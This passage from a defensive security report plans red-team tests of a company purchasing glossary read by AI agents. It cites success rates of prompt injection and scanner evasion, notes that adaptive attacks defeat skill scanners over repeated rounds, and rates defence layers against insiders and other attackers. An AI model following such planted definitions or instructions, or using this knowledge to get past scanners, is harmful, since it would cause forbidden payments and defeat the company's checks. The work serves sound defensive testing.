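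The Decoder reported no successful attack on Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, which by the same calculation is consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3%. These limits apply only to attacks like the ones tested. For example, VentureBeat reported 200 failed attempts on Opus 4.6 in a coding environment, but some attacks on it succeeded in a graphical one.

### A test plan for the purchasing glossary

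The company should write down the terms of the test before it starts, or it will be tempted to stop when the results look good. It runs everything in a test copy with invented suppliers and no connection to the bank. The plan could look like this:

| What to fix | Choice for the glossary |
|---|---|
| Knowledge | The testers read the payment policy, the screening rules and past changes. In a second round, they also see the conformance cases. |
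| Access | First an ordinary employee's account with access to the wiki and the term form, then a purchasing manager's account |
| Attempts | 100 proposed changes per round, with results reported after 1, 10 and 100 |
| Attacks | At least half are misleading definitions. The rest include hidden instructions, changed links and competing entries. |
| Harm | Euros paid in the test copy that the payment policy forbids |
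| Cost | Honest changes rejected or delayed, correct invoices held back, and hours of staff time |

Fixing what the attacker can see and change makes it possible to compare defences. One of the tests in *APEX* (2026) is a useful model. The attacker sees the tool list, the original poisoned description and the defence's response to earlier attempts, and may rewrite that description but not the tool's name or input format. Because the attacker adapts to each defence, two defences may face different texts under the same rules.

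The number of successful attacks can hide gaps in what the testers tried. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios over 150 attempts. The figure fell to 36% when the attacker had to use one particular technique, which the general attacker had not fully used. *AutoPI* therefore also counts how many kinds of attack succeed at least once.

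Their list covers only ways of wording a planted instruction, so a maintainer who used it would have to add misleading definitions. Someone from purchasing should write the definitions, because the fake entries in the Oracle Poisoning study worked once they matched the house style. Testers who don't know the business would mostly write clumsy entries, which would make the defences look better than they are.

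If the company tunes a scanner on sample attacks, it should reserve all the samples from some sources for testing, because Wang and colleagues' best detector of malicious skills did much worse on unfamiliar sources. For the glossary, the company could adjust its defences to one tester's edits and then try them on edits by a second tester who worked separately.

Malicious samples borrowed from an existing benchmark also need checking. In *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) removed duplicates from the 703 malicious skills in MalSkillBench that came from a real registry, which left 193. They found clear malicious intent in only 148 of these.

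The plan measures payments because detection is only a means of preventing harm. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) examines how the labels used in an MCP security test can partly define the outcome it reports. This would happen in the purchasing test if the company counted every run with a poisoned entry as harmful. An agent may read the entry and still pass the invoice to staff, or a scanner may flag the entry after the payment has been made.

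A program can compare payments with the policy. If the testers use a language model as the judge instead, they should check its verdicts by hand, because Nasr and colleagues found that such judges can be fooled.

The company also sends a few hundred honest changes from past years through the same defences, with the same settings, to measure how many are wrongly rejected. Otherwise, defences that rejected everything would get a perfect score. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of six skill scanners, the best missed 7.0% of malicious skills and flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. Swapping the language model behind another scanner changed its F1 score on one set of skills from 0.16 to 0.79. The company should therefore repeat the test whenever a supplier changes a scanner's model, and also after fixing the weaknesses that the testers found.

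### Making each attempt cost more

If retries give the attacker the advantage, the defender can make them scarce or risky. Damianakis and Psounis note that for a real attacker "every failed attempt is a chance to be caught." Suppose that a failed attempt exposes the attacker with probability c, and that exposure ends the attack for good. An attacker who otherwise keeps trying succeeds with probability

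p / (p + (1 − p) × c)

If each attempt has a 5% chance of success (p = 5%) and failures never expose the attacker (c = 0), an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed. The probability of success falls to about 34% if one failure in ten exposes the attacker, and to less than 10% if one in two does. It falls because defenders investigate the person who sent a rejected attack, even though the scanners are no better at detecting attacks.

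Barring an attacker from a registry requires some knowledge of who the publisher is. The ClawHavoc attackers needed only a week-old GitHub account, and they could easily have replaced a blocked one. If a registry checks a company registration or an identity document and bars the publisher after a confirmed attack, an attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt needs 20 identities on average to succeed once. Identity checks don't stop someone who steals an honest publisher's account, and they exclude some people who have good reasons to stay anonymous.

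Submission limits slow the attacker down. At one submission a day, 59 attempts take about two months instead of an afternoon. *Seeing Is Not Screening* (2026) reports that attacks on existing skill scanners succeeded much more often as the attacker revised them over more rounds, so allowing fewer rounds should help. The limit has to apply to a person or organisation rather than an account, because an attacker can open many accounts.

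A *delay before updates take effect* gives people time to notice a bad change. One day would have been enough for the Paperclip attacker's Python packages, which others reported within hours, but not for the skills, which stayed online for weeks. A delay works only if somebody examines the new version in the meantime. It also postpones security fixes, so the maintainer needs a faster route that requires a second person's signature.

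A registry can also *withhold detailed verdicts*. An automated attacker improves by comparing scores, and Nasr and colleagues say that a plain yes or no would make its search close to random guessing. They give this as a reason for their design but didn't measure the effect. Human attackers may depend less on scores, since the contest participants succeeded with limited feedback.

ClawHub currently publishes its scanners' audit reports. Yang and colleagues collected usable reports from each of two scanners for more than 83,000 skills. Four scanners that public registries use also have public source code, so an attacker can run them privately as often as necessary. Withholding these scanners' verdicts would achieve little unless the registry added a check that outsiders can't run.

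### How much to keep secret

Secrecy also hurts honest publishers. Yang and colleagues found that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills it analysed, most of which are probably harmless. An author who learns only that a skill failed can't fix it or show that the scanner is wrong.

Keeping a scanner's code closed also prevents outside researchers from studying and improving it in this way. Yang and colleagues could study only scanners with public code. They traced how these scanners reached their verdicts and found cases where a scanner had detected an attack but then dismissed it or rated it too minor to block. They used these findings to rewrite one scanner's instructions, which improved its average F1 in eight of nine settings, by up to 22.7 percentage points. Nasr and colleagues likewise ask developers to publish defences in a form that others can easily try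 to attack.

A registry can be open about its scanner without telling every stranger exactly why a submission failed. It can publish the scanner's design and error rates, and give all authors a broad reason for rejection, such as "undeclared network access". An author with a verified identity can get the full report and appeal to a human reviewer.

Dziemian and colleagues handled their contest data similarly. They published the test environment and 95 attacks that worked on an open model but not on any closed one. Each AI developer received the attacks on its own models, and the British and American institutes received everything.

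This is a reasonable compromise, but the company shouldn't rely on the secrecy. The automated attack on MELON succeeded in 95% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the defence, and still in 76% when the attacker didn't know about it. The testers should therefore get all the details that the company withholds from others. When an employee's change to the glossary fails a conformance case, the head of purchasing should tell them which part of the policy it contradicts, without showing them the case.

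### The layers compared by attacker

The table rates each layer of defence against each of the four kinds of attacker in the threat model. "Adaptive" marks a judgement based on tests in which the attacker revised the attacks, "fixed" marks one based on tests with a set list of attacks, and "argued" marks one that follows only from how the layer works. Many of the tests used web pages, emails or code, so applying their results to shared definitions is an inference.

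| Layer | Opportunist | Patient publisher | Insider | Compromised maintainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Catch many copied attacks (fixed) | Miss more after each revision (adaptive) | Miss changed meanings (argued) | Miss changed meanings (argued) |
| Review by the term's owner | Stops entries with no clear purpose (argued) | Can accept a harmless first version (argued) | Works if a second person reviews (argued) | Fails if the attacker holds the reviewer's account (argued) |
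| Signatures and pins | Keep unapproved entries out (argued) | Stop later changes, if links are pinned too (argued) | Stop edits made after approval (argued) | Fail unless a second person must sign (argued) |
| Second source and conformance cases | Expose many false facts (fixed) | Expose many false facts (fixed) | Fail if the insider can edit the source or knows the gaps in the cases (argued) | Work if the stolen account can't change them (argued) |
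| Model trained against injection | Resists most single attempts (adaptive) | Gives way to repeated attempts (adaptive) | Follows false meanings (fixed) | Follows false meanings (fixed) |
| Limits on tools and data | Block forbidden actions (fixed) | Held in two narrow tests (adaptive) | Allow payments that look correct (argued) | Allow payments that look correct (argued) |
| Payment caps and sign-off | Limit the loss (argued) | Limit the loss (argued) | Limit the loss, unless the insider signs off (argued) | Limit the loss, if someone else signs off (argued) |
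| Quarantine of entries that agents write | Stops copies from spreading (argued) | Stops copies from spreading (argued) | Fails if the insider can promote entries (argued) | Fails if the stolen account can promote entries (argued) |

All four table cells that report adaptive tests concern outside attackers. Insiders and stolen accounts are the most likely ways into a closed glossary, but the evidence on defences against them comes only from fixed tests and arguments. The company should therefore test these routes first, beginning with an ordinary employee's account and the purchasing wiki.
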